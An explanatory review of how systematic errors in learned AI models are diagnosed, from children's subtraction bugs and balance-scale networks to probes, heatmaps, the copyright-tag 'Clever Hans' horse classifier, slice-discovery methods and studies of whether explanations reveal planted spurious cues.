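# Diagnosing systematic errors in learned AI models from their internal representations

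## What it means to diagnose a systematic error

A systematic error is a mistake that, unlike a random slip, recurs across a definable group of inputs because the cases share a cause. Learned AI models, which get their behaviour from examples rather than written instructions, make many kinds of systematic errors. For example, an image classifier may fail on every picture that contains a printed tag, and a language model may get a whole class of sums wrong. Diagnosing such an error means finding the shared cause. Investigators can examine a complete record of the numbers the model computed on the way to its answer, but researchers disagree about how useful that record is to someone who does not already have a hypothesis about which features of the input the model uses.

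Patterson, South and colleagues (2026), in *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development*, a guide to extracting facts from medical records by computer, advise developers to fix systematic errors first, because one fix removes many failures. If a term is missing from the system's dictionary, the system will miss it in every record, and adding the term fixes all of those errors. They regard random errors, such as those caused by novel misspellings and very rare phrasings, as the practical limit on the system's performance. They put facts invented by language models in a third class, since no missing rule or odd input produces them. This separation may be premature, because diagnosis might show that invented facts share a cause.

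### A rule that predicts the next mistake

The clearest diagnoses of this kind come from schoolchildren's arithmetic. Suppose a child writes 305 − 128 = 223, when the correct answer is 177. In every column the child has taken the smaller digit from the larger: 8 − 5 = 3, 2 − 0 = 2, 3 − 1 = 2. This diagnosis is much more specific than "the child cannot borrow". It predicts the exact wrong answer to a new problem (354 − 128 should come out as 234), and it predicts that the child will be right wherever no lower digit exceeds the one above it. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) gives the rule's result for 15300 − 9522 as 14222, where the correct answer is 5778.

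*Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (Brown and Burton, 1978) presents a method for explaining why a student makes a mistake, rather than just identifying it. The method starts from a correct account of subtraction, split into small procedures such as looking up a fact or borrowing from the next column. Each procedure has faulty versions, two or three on average. A computer swaps these in, alone or combined, and keeps those that reproduce the student's answers.

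One pupil in the 1977 report had a teacher who thought for much of the school year that his arithmetic was random. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the carry digit and forgot the units. When a word problem called for 2975 + 1828, he answered 3191, and the teacher, who saw only the answer, concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well. He also thought multiplication worked column by column, like addition, so with the same habit he got 24 for 68 × 46.

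A rule that fits the known answers may still be wrong. Brown and colleagues built a game, BUGGY, in which a computer plays a pupil and teachers try to find the pupil's error. The teachers pass only if they can predict its answers to five new problems. One team saw 17 + 5 = 13 and decided that the pupil added the carry digit to the units digit (7 + 5 is 12, and 1 + 2 is 3). On that rule 21 + 39 should give 51, but the computer answered 15. It then answered 21 to 51 + 1707. All three answers fit a pupil who adds up every digit. Any diagnosis should be tested on new cases for which the rival explanations predict different answers.

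A program that works this way finds only the faults that someone has thought of and written in. Brown and colleagues give the example of a pupil who writes 9s and later misreads them as 7s, an error that a model of addition will never catch if it leaves out copying the problem down. Brown and VanLehn later reported that BUGGY and its successor had analysed thousands of students' work and yielded an extensive catalogue of subtraction bugs. Even so, Orey and Burton (1992) report in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that diagnostic programs of this type failed on about half of the children they analysed. Some of those children may have followed no stable rule, and others may have followed one that was missing from the catalogue.

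The word "diagnosis" also covers several tasks. Brown and colleagues cite a 1971 scheme by West with four steps: separate conceptual errors from careless ones, identify the exact bug, determine its basis, and remedy it. For AI models, the nearest equivalents are detecting an error (showing that failures cluster on some group of inputs), locating it (finding the layer or component where the computation goes wrong), explaining it (working out what the model computes instead, and why), and repairing it. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the others. An engineer can repair a fault by training on more examples without learning where it was. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, takes its title from the opposite problem, in which knowing where an error arises does not provide a way to correct it.

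### What the child takes in

A wrong rule can result from what the learner takes in. The psychologist Robert Siegler studied this in 1976 with a balance scale. Weights sit on pegs on either side of a pivot, and the child predicts which side would go down if the beam were released. The correct method is to multiply weight by distance from the pivot on each side and compare the products (the torques). Children up to about six or seven typically compare only the weights. If one side has three weights on the second peg and the other has two on the fourth, they choose the side with three, although its product is 6 and the other side's is 8.

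Schapiro and McClelland's *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* describes the four rules Siegler proposed for the balance-scale task. Under the simplest rule, the child considers only weight. Under the next, the child also considers distance, but only when the weights are equal. Older children consider both but have no consistent way to decide when the two conflict. A minority of adolescents and adults multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the products. Siegler built his test from six types of problem so that each rule would produce a different pattern of right and wrong answers. McClelland and Jenkins (1991), in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*, report that about 90% of the children fitted one of the four rules.

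Siegler then found that two groups of children gave the same wrong answers for different reasons. He gave five-year-olds and eight-year-olds who all judged by weight alone problems in which weight and distance conflict, and let them see what the beam did. The eight-year-olds very often moved to a better rule, while the five-year-olds kept their rule or became inconsistent. In a further experiment, he asked children to look at an arrangement of weights and then rebuild it. The younger ones usually got the number of weights right but rarely put them on the right pegs, which suggests that they had never encoded distance. After training in encoding distance, the younger children could learn from the conflict problems as the older ones had.

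Psychologists still argue about how literally to take the rules. Some hold that a child retrieves an explicit rule from memory and applies it. Others, including Schapiro and McClelland, hold that the rule only approximates an underlying graded process. Children are more likely to answer as a more advanced rule would when the difference in torque is large, which supports the graded view because a strict rule gives no reason to expect it. Jansen and van der Maas found support for rules when they tested 314 children in 2001, whose scores clustered at the levels that two of the rules predict, with few in between. Schapiro and McClelland responded with a simulated network that changes only in small steps and still reproduces nearly all of those data. A rule can therefore predict a child's answers well without producing them. It is hard to investigate this further in a child, but in a network one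 can examine the internal process directly.

### The inside of a small network

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable connection strengths, adds the results, and computes its own output from the sum. These unit outputs are the network's activations. During training, the network receives examples, and a procedure slightly adjusts each connection strength to bring the network's final output closer to the right answer.

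McClelland and Jenkins describe a network of this sort for the balance scale. It has twenty input units, ten for weights and ten for distances; four hidden units, two for each dimension; and two output units, one for each side of the beam. They trained it on relatively few problems in which distance varied, because they assumed that children also have more experience with weight. The network passed through roughly the same stages that Siegler had seen in children.

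After 20 rounds of training, one version of the network judged by weight alone, and its hidden units for distance encoded nothing useful. After 40 rounds it still judged by weight alone, but those units now encoded which side had the greater distance, too weakly to change the output. Exposure to a set of conflict problems made the 20-round network's performance decay towards randomness, while the 40-round network moved up to the next rule after a single exposure. The change between rounds 20 and 40 had been visible in the hidden units but not in the answers on the standard test.

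### Carrying information and using it

At 40 rounds, an observer could decode distance from the network's activations, but distance did not affect the network's judgements. Much of the trouble in diagnosing larger models comes from confusing information that can be decoded with information that affects the model's judgements. Writers add to the confusion by calling both "representations".

*Use and usability* (2026), a review of the concept of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, starts from the loosest definition, under which any internal state that carries information about something represents it. A person's heart rate would then represent their excitement, and every hidden layer would represent the network's input. The philosopher Harding proposed a stricter standard in 2023, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) summarises as three conditions.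 A pattern of activation represents a property if it carries information about that property, the system uses the information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states the information condition formally. If h(x) is the activations on input x and Z is the property, the mutual information I(h(x); Z) must be high enough for someone to train a classifier that predicts Z from h(x). Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. The formula does not cover what the rest of the network does with h(x), so use must be a separate condition. *Representation in large language models* accepts conditions close to these two but considers misrepresentation unnecessary for deciding whether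 something is a representation. For diagnosis, it is useful to define an internal representation as a pattern of activation that carries information about something and that later computation uses. Whether it must also be capable of being false is a matter for philosophical accounts of false belief.

### Tools for reading a language model

The networks behind current chatbots are transformers. Suppose a transformer receives "3 − 8 =" and answers 5, dropping the minus sign. The model splits the text into tokens, here roughly one per symbol, and turns each into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers, often several dozen, then revises those lists. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information between positions, so the list at the equals sign can include information about the 3 and the 8. The feed-forward part works on each position separately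 and might turn "three, minus, eight" into something closer to "five, negative". After the last layer, an output step computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. A higher score makes a token more likely to come next.

A probe is a small classifier trained to recover a stated property from a model's activations. To probe for the sign of a subtraction result, an investigator runs the model on many subtractions, saves the activations h at some layer, labels each problem positive or negative, and fits weights w and an offset b so that w·h + b is above zero for positive results and below zero for negative ones. If the probe also works on new problems, the sign is decodable at that layer. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) reports this experiment on the final layers of Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. When the result was negative, pretrained models often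 got the size of the answer right but left off the minus sign, even though the activations consistently separated positive from negative results. The paper concludes that the models encode the sign but fail to pass it on to the output.

That is a reasonable guess, but the probe shows only that the model's activations contain information about the sign, not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, points out that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses, and *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the same difficulty for probing in general. The sign of a subtraction depends only on which number is larger, and a model could represent that comparison without using it to write the answer. The error is also not permanent. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, five models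 instructed to show their steps on 48 subtractions such as 476 − 675 wrote the right sign in 237 of 240 cases.

The same study uses the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to a middle layer as if it were the last. For "3 − 8 =", the top token might be meaningless a third of the way through the layers, then "5", then a minus sign near the end. The study tracks how strongly the prediction at each layer favours the sign the model eventually writes, and classes the model's commitment to that sign as late if it comes in the final quarter of the layers. The lens needs no training or labels, but it shows only what an activation implies about the next token.

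Probes require someone to name the property first. Looking at single units avoids this, but units tend to respond to several unrelated things at once (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). This is why there is interest in the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained without labels to reconstruct the activations from a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at a time. The investigator then looks at the inputs that activate a feature. If one feature is active for "3 − 8", "12 − 40" and "ten below zero", the investigator might name it "negative number".

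To find out whether the model uses what these tools recover, the investigator has to change the model's activations and check whether the answer changes. Ablation switches a component off, for example by setting its output to zero. Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Suppose the model leaves the minus sign off its answer to "3 − 8 =" but includes it when the prompt asks for the steps. The investigator copies an activation from the successful run into the failing one, at one layer and at the position where the answer begins. If the minus sign appears, the copied activation supplied something the failing run lacked and the later layers could use.

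### Three senses of "attends to"

The claim that Siegler's five-year-olds did not attend to distance is clear enough. Saying that a transformer did not attend to something can mean three different things, and one can be true while another is false. An example is a model that classifies the film review "Slow at first, but superb" as favourable.

Attention weights set how much information an attention step takes from each position. The final position might take 0.6 of its mixture from "superb". That weight doesn't establish that the model relied on the word "superb", because a model has many sets of attention weights, the list of numbers at "superb" may already include much information from "slow" and "but", and later layers may not use the information passed to the final position. Sharkey and colleagues note research in which studying attention patterns proved misleading.

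An attribution is a score for how much an input feature or internal component contributed to a given output. A common method measures how much the model's score for a label such as "favourable" changes when the numbers representing each word change slightly. Different methods can rank the same words differently, so an attribution needs to be checked by changing the words themselves and seeing how the output changes.

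Reliance is the sense that matters most for diagnosis. A model relies on a cue if changing the cue changes the output. For example, a sentiment classifier relies on the word "superb" in a review if replacing it with "dreadful" flips the verdict. Saying that an image classifier relies on a tag and ignores the animal is a prediction about what it will do when the tag is removed. The test's result depends on what the investigator chooses to change. If the review also contains "a triumph", changing either expression alone may leave the verdict the same, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

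### Whether the hypothesis has to come first

The two positions disagree about that decision. One holds that the internal representations are enough. Sharkey and colleagues call the corresponding method reverse engineering, which means splitting the network into parts and then working out what each part does. The best argument for it is that a network's concepts may differ from ours. They cite a small transformer that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. A person would add and carry, but the transformer used a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. No catalogue of plausible mistakes would have included this method, just as the subtraction programs' catalogues contained nothing that fit half of the children.

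The opposing view is that an investigator first needs a hypothesis about what the system attends to, because activations come without labels. In concept-based interpretability, which fits this view, researchers propose concepts that the network might use and then look for the components that correspond to them. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and decoded from its activations which tiles lay on which squares. They could do this because they knew to look for the state of the board. The balance-scale work is a more mixed case. In one of McClelland and Jenkins's simulations, the design fixed which hidden units received the distances, but training determined which of those units came to do similar work. The researchers therefore sorted them into two sets by how their activations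 varied together, and plotted the average activation of one set against that of the other for a range of distance problems. After training on distance, the points fell into three clusters. The clusters were present in the activations, but the experimenters supplied the letters that gave them meaning (left, right, balanced), using their knowledge of which problem produced each point.

SAEs seem to offer the strongest support for the first view, since no one tells them what to find, but in early 2025 that support was partial. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers passed GPT-4's activations through an SAE with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the SAE had lost a good deal of the information in the activations. The features an SAE finds also depend on the text it learns from, so whoever chooses that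 text partly determines the result. For example, SAEs trained on chat transcripts had a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on general text mostly did not.

Both sides need hypotheses. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as splitting the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and then testing them. The two sides disagree about where the hypothesis comes from. If studying the activations can lead investigators to a cause that nobody had in mind, the first view is right about something important, even if a person has to put the cause into words and devise the test. If investigators find the cause only when they already suspect it and have chosen their labels and comparisons to suit, the internal evidence has confirmed a diagnosis that someone made from outside the model. To tell which happened with a particular error, one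 has to know who named the cue and at what stage.

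## Image classifiers that read a tag instead of the picture

In 2015, Bach, Montavon and colleagues reported in *Analyzing Classifiers* that an image classifier was recognising horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Nobody had suspected the tag beforehand, so the case is good evidence of how much an investigator with no hypothesis can learn from the inside of a model. The researchers had set out to compare two programs that decide which of 20 kinds of object a photograph contains. They tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of labelled photographs long used as a standard benchmark. One program was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that measures the pattern of light and dark in many small patches. It summarises the distribution of those measurements over the whole picture and over seven parts of it, then gives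 each number in the summary a learned weight.

The two programs did almost equally well on horses, and their scores gave no sign of a fault. The Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.45%, and the network had 81.60%. Average precision measures how well a program ranks pictures with the object above pictures without it.

The team then used layer-wise relevance propagation to compute an attribution for every pixel. This method divides the program's output score among the inputs to the last layer, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats the step layer by layer down to the pixels. If a unit holds 6 points of relevance, and the two units beneath it contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, they receive 4 and 2 points. In symbols, unit i receives R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j, where z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j. In the basic version, the total stays the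 same at every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. Colouring each pixel by its score produces a heatmap.

On the horse picture the team examined, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse itself, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted almost entirely the bottom left corner. When the researchers looked closely at that corner, they saw the tag. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found similar tags on about a fifth of the collection's horse pictures, all from one horse-themed online archive. The tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.)

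A heatmap only attributes a prediction to parts of the image, so the researchers also tested whether the classifiers relied on the tag. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse.

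The heatmap showed where the cue was, but a person had to recognise those few pixels as a copyright tag and know that a tag is not part of a horse. Heat outside the object does not by itself indicate a mistake. Bach and colleagues thought it quite sensible that rail tracks counted towards "train". They were more worried that the Fisher vector classifier recognised boats by the water beneath them. When Lapuschkin and colleagues later tested it on a picture of a shipwreck on land, it labelled the picture "aeroplane".

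Lapuschkin and colleagues also suggest why only one of the programs learned to use the tag. The Fisher vector classifier had learned from a small collection, and it summarized different parts of the picture separately, which made it easy to give weight to something that always sits near the bottom. The network had already trained on ImageNet, a far larger collection with labels that include "zebra" and "sorrel" (a chestnut horse), so it had learned what horses look like before it saw the tags. This explanation is plausible, but it came from knowing how the two programs were built and trained, and could not have come from the heatmaps.

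### Sorting the heatmaps by machine

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, and the reader may pick only pictures without the cue. The 2019 study therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups the heatmaps for a whole class of pictures.

SpRAy groups heatmaps without being given any information about tags or horses. It first shrinks each heatmap to a small grid, 20 by 20 in the main experiments, and links it to the few heatmaps most similar to it. Let W be a table with a 1 wherever two heatmaps share a link and a 0 elsewhere, and let D be a table with each heatmap's number of links on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The eigenvalues of the matrix L = D − W, which are numbers that summarise its structure, include one zero for each completely separate group of heatmaps. Groups in real data usually have some links between them, so the researchers look for a few eigenvalues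 close to zero followed by a jump. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests how many groups there are, and a standard clustering algorithm then assigns each heatmap to one of them.

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, the jumps came after the third and fourth eigenvalues. In one group, the heat was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two groups it was on the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The network's heatmaps formed a single group. Sorting the photographs instead of the heatmaps did not separate the tagged ones, because the algorithm grouped them by scene and colour.

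Lapuschkin and colleagues write that this summary of the classifier's strategies needed no human interaction, but this is true only of the sorting. People had to name the groups, and they had known about the tag since 2015, so for horses the clustering confirmed an earlier discovery.

Aeroplanes are better evidence that clustering can find a cue nobody has thought of. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. Around an aeroplane in flight, this usually produces smooth strips of blue. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye and noticed nothing odd about the strips. When they ran SpRAy, the gaps between the eigenvalues for aeroplanes were unusually large, and one small group of heatmaps had its heat along the top and bottom edges.

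The researchers suspected that the network treated a plain border as a sign of an aeroplane. To test this, they filled the border with a mirrored part of the image, sky blue, a random colour or random noise, or cropped the image instead. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score, and noise, which least resembles a plain border, lowered it most. Adding a border of a suitable plain colour to pictures of other things raised their aeroplane score. The bias was minor, since the network still recognised aeroplanes mainly by the aeroplane itself, but clustering had exposed it after manual inspection failed to.

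Comparing accuracy alone would have missed these cues, because the two programs' scores differed most on birds, dogs and sheep and were much closer on horses, boats and aeroplanes. Accuracy can also suggest the wrong cue. Both programs did better on horse pictures that contained a hurdle, but the heatmaps suggest that only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdle as a cue. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees, and it probably did well because a horse photographed from the front in mid-jump is easy to recognise.

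An obvious weakness of SpRAy is that it compares heatmaps square by square. The heatmaps resemble each other when a tag always sits near the same corner, but not when the tag moves around the picture or when the cue has no location, such as overall sharpness.

### Grouping the mistakes

SpRAy sorts all the pictures of a class, whether or not the classifier got them right. Slice discovery, a related family of methods, looks for groups of inputs (slices) on which a model does badly. For example, a program that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays may rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, and so miss patients who have not been treated yet. Hospital records may not show who has a drain, so nobody can look up the error rate for patients without one. Slice discovery is meant to find such a group from the data. The methods differ mainly in how they define similarity between mistakes.

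d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, use the model's own last hidden layer, on the assumption that inputs the model treats alike have similar activations there. Their method places a sphere in the space of activations and adjusts its centre and size to make the average loss inside it as high as possible. (Loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce.) An input with activations x gets the weight max(1 − τ‖x − μ‖², 0), where μ is the centre and a larger τ makes the sphere smaller. The total weight must stay above a chosen minimum, or the sphere would shrink onto a few freak cases. After finding one such region, the method discounts the losses inside it and searches again.

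They tried this on a network that predicts the perceived gender of a face. The first region contained faces in profile, the second mostly young children, the third many faces in shadow or partly hidden, the fourth Black faces in poor light, and the fifth Asian faces. The method had no labels for pose, age or race. On language models, it found a failure the researchers had not expected, on Spanish passages in an otherwise English dataset. But people had to describe each region by looking at its contents, and d'Eon and colleagues admit that some regions were hard to interpret. Choosing the size of the sphere also took judgement. Regions covering about 0.1% of the data were too narrow to share a describable trait, and regions covering 10% included too many inputs that the model handled well.

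Such methods are hard to evaluate on ordinary models because nobody has a full list of the models' faults. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) therefore built 1,235 test cases with known weak groups, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created the weak groups by making a subgroup rare in training, tying the label to an irrelevant attribute, or giving one subgroup many wrong labels. Their own method, also called Domino, found only 36% of the groups, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods found.

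Domino doesn't use the activations of the model under examination. It passes each input through a second model such as CLIP, which learned from captioned images to give a picture and its description similar lists of numbers. It then fits a mixture model, a statistical model that treats the data as a blend of overlapping groups. The fit maximises

Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) · P(z_i | S_j) · P(y_i | S_j)^γ · P(ŷ_i | S_j)^γ

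where S_j is group j, z_i is the second model's list of numbers for input i, y_i is the correct label and ŷ_i is the examined model's answer. Without the last two factors, this would just group inputs that look alike. With them, it favours groups that also share a type of mistake, such as pictures of empty sky that a bird detector labels "bird". The setting γ controls how much the type of mistake counts.

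To name a group, Domino averages the second model's numbers for the group's members, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the closest phrase from a list of thousands. On photographs, Domino ranked the right name or a synonym first for 41.0% of the groups that involved an irrelevant attribute and 34.7% of the rare groups. Domino goes further than Spotlight because it names the groups as well as finding them. But it can only choose phrases on the list, and the phrase it picks describes what the pictures have in common, which may not be what misled the classifier.

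Eyuboglu and colleagues also tested the same procedure with the faulty classifier's own activations. For photographs, they measured the share of the ten highest-ranked inputs for a group that really belonged to it. This share was nearly 15 percentage points lower with the classifier's activations than with CLIP's. The gap was much smaller when the fault was reliance on an irrelevant attribute, and for faults of that kind on chest X-rays, the classifier's activations were competitive. The researchers' explanation is that a model relying on an attribute probably has to encode it. A model that fails on a rare subgroup may never have learned to distinguish that subgroup, in which case its activations contain little that would help an investigator find it.

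For irrelevant attributes in photographs, a much simpler method also beat Domino's mixture model by sorting the pictures by correct label and predicted label. If a classifier has learned to associate sky with birds, many of the pictures it wrongly labels "bird" will show sky, and this sorting already groups them together.

Grouping mistakes by the classifier's activations or by CLIP's does not guarantee that mistakes in the same group have the same cause. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) explicitly requires that the errors in a slice be "wrong for the same reason". Its method estimates how much the loss on each test input would change if each training example had been missing, then groups the inputs for which the same examples mattered. If only the model's last layer is considered, two inputs tend to land in the same group when (y −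 p)·(y′ − p′) × (x·x′) is large, where x and x′ are their activations and y − p is the gap between the correct answer and the model's probabilities. So the inputs need both similar activations and similar mistakes. Domino needs a hard-to-tune setting to achieve this. The method outperformed earlier ones on two benchmarks, but it identifies the reason only as a set of training examples, and a person would still have to work out what in those examples misled the model.

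### Explanations from a second model

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) objects to taking any explanation from a second model. CLIP has no access to how the classifier reached its answer, so its description of a group may miss the real cause and may add its own biases. In one example, a face classifier mistook a group of women for men. Domino's explanation for the errors was "man", and another method that relies on a second model gave "native".

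CB-SLICE works with concept bottleneck models, which first predict a fixed list of concepts from an image, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then compute their answer from those predictions alone. One can therefore change a single concept prediction and see how much the answer changes. CB-SLICE finds the concepts for which this change affects the answer most on misclassified images, then groups the images by the model's predictions for those concepts. It then changes concept predictions again to find which concepts define each group.

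In the Waterbirds benchmark, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The model still classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. In one group that it got wrong, CB-SLICE found that the model had also wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of the birds with that label are waterbirds. The mistake seems to have come from size and background together, whereas the textbook diagnosis would be that the model relied on the background. In another test, where the model had to add two handwritten digits, CB-SLICE found an error that nobody had planted. The model read some 3s on the right as 2s, and so gave 5 where the sum was 6.

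Konforti and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets with known weak groups, again by checking the ten inputs ranked highest for each group. On the digit sums, CB-SLICE scored between 0.95 and 1.0, and no other method scored above 0.55. On Waterbirds, it scored 0.78 under one training scheme and 0.83 under the other, while Domino scored 0.72 and 0.62. On a set of cats and dogs, it only tied with an older method under one of the two schemes.

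These scores probably overstate how well the method works, because in all four datasets the list of concepts already included the cue that the method was supposed to find. For example, the researchers added the background to the list for Waterbirds and the colour red to the list for the digits, where red ink was the false cue. CB-SLICE could still discover which of the listed concepts mattered and how they combined, but it could not have named a copyright tag that nobody had listed. The subtraction programs' catalogues had the same limitation. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on complete and accurate concept labels. CB-SLICE also explains a bottleneck model trained for the purpose, which may not make the same mistakes as the classifier already in use.

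### Known and unknown cues

The experts who found the horse tag had helped develop the method they were examining. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied how well other users would detect such a problem. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and hasn't been told that it relies on a hospital tag.

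To create models with a known fault, they planted cues in the training images. One was a hospital tag reading "MGH", one was a pattern of vertical stripes, and the third was a blurred background. Each cue appeared only with a single class, so that in X-rays of hands, for instance, the tag marked children before puberty. They also used X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. (Researchers have since planted faults in language models for the same purpose.)

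They then checked that each model had learned to rely on its cue. They took images that lacked the cue and that the model did not assign to the marked class, added the cue, and measured the proportion that the model switched to that class, which they call the spurious score. A model counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. This tests reliance directly, but only someone who already knows the cue can run it.

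The trial covered three kinds of explanation: attribution heatmaps, rankings of the training examples that most influenced an answer, and concept testing with concept activation vectors. Been Kim, one of the trial's authors, introduced the last method with colleagues in 2018.

To test whether a dog classifier uses tags, a user collects pictures with and without tags and trains a probe to tell the two sets apart from the activations at one layer. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction in which the activations become more "tagged". So far, this shows only that the tag can be decoded from the activations. To get closer to testing whether the classifier relies on the tag, the user calculates, for each picture of, say, a poodle, whether moving the activations slightly along v would raise the classifier's score for "poodle". The result is the share of poodle pictures for which it would.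 The method requires a hypothesis from the start, because the user has to think of tags before collecting the pictures.

For heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues devised three measures. Each compares two images using an index of visual similarity that equals 1 when they are identical. The known-cue measure compares the faulty model's heatmap for a tagged picture with an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag, so a high value is good. The cause-for-concern measure compares the faulty and clean models' heatmaps for a picture without the tag. A high value there is bad, because the faulty model would look normal to someone who had no tagged pictures. The false-alarm measure compares the two models' heatmaps for a tagged picture. If it is high, a clean model could look as though it relied on the tag. With the tag planted in the hand X-rays, four common ways of computing heatmaps gave these averages:

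| Heatmap method | Known cue | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The heatmaps highlight a visible tag when the investigator knows to use tagged pictures. They also tend to highlight the tag when the model doesn't use it, so it is worth cutting the tag out before trusting a heatmap, as the horse researchers did. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred-background fault, even when the investigator knew about the blur.

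Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown tag either, but their figures are less convincing here. On their scale, values from 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity. Three of the four cause-for-concern values for hands fall in that range, as do the corresponding three for knees (0.32 to 0.35). The faulty and clean models' heatmaps therefore looked rather different, even for pictures without the tag. Only guided backpropagation made them look much alike.

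That difference would not necessarily help the engineer, who has one model and no clean copy to compare it with. Two clean models with different random starting points might also produce different heatmaps, so without that comparison we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the fault. The figures do show that the heatmaps differ, so people can't be missing an unknown tag because the heatmaps look the same. The evidence that people do miss it has to come from the study of people.

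The evidence on concept testing has a similar gap. The method detected the tag and the stripes when researchers tested for them, but did poorly on the blur. When they tested only other concepts, they found no statistically significant difference between the faulty and clean models. This is what we would expect if the method can't detect concepts left off its list, but the result doesn't show that there was no difference.

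### What 200 people made of the explanations

For the user study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants judged dog-breed classifiers and rated how likely they were to recommend each for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible false cues and told the other group nothing. Some participants saw one of the three kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the model's predictions. The median ratings were:

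| Explanation shown | Clean model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Clean model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept testing | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only one median for a faulty model fell below the midpoint, and it came from participants who had concept testing and a warning. Adebayo and colleagues therefore report that nobody rejected a faulty model without knowing about the cue, and that a warning led people to reject one only when they also had concept testing.

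The medians also support a milder reading, in which something in the explanations seems to have made people more cautious even without a warning. Among people who weren't warned, all three kinds of explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, and the paper marks each result as statistically significant. Those given heatmaps or concept testing rated the clean model a point higher than the faulty one, while the control group rated the two the same. Warning the participants who had concept testing lowered both ratings by a point, which left the gap unchanged but put the faulty model below the midpoint.

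Differences of a single point are weak evidence, however. In the control group, participants who had been warned preferred the faulty model by a point, although they saw no explanation that could account for it. The study reasonably supports the claim that people who do not know the cue will not reject a faulty model on the basis of these explanations, but it does not rule out that the explanations contain signs of the fault. It also did not include a method like SpRAy, which looks for patterns across a whole class of pictures and had found the aeroplane borders after people missed them.

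### A machine that reads the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested whether the explanations contain such a sign. They first criticised the similarity measures, using a toy task with a planted stripe. They constructed ideal heatmaps, which showed exactly what each model relied on, and compared them with heatmaps of pure noise. The cause-for-concern measure was 0.991 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.996 for the noise, so it could not distinguish a perfect explanation from a useless one. Adebayo and colleagues had reported that two images of random noise score below 0.00023 on the same index. The scale from "weak" to "high" therefore seems to mean little outside the setting it was developed in, which is another reason not to treat the 0.35 to 0.39 as strong evidence either way.

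Their alternative replaces the human reader with a trained classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 faulty models and 100 clean ones on simple computer-drawn shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 of each to predict whether an explanation came from a faulty model, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. The divergence score is the proportion it classifies correctly, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because the score is an accuracy, it can compare heatmaps with other kinds of explanation, which the similarity measures could not.

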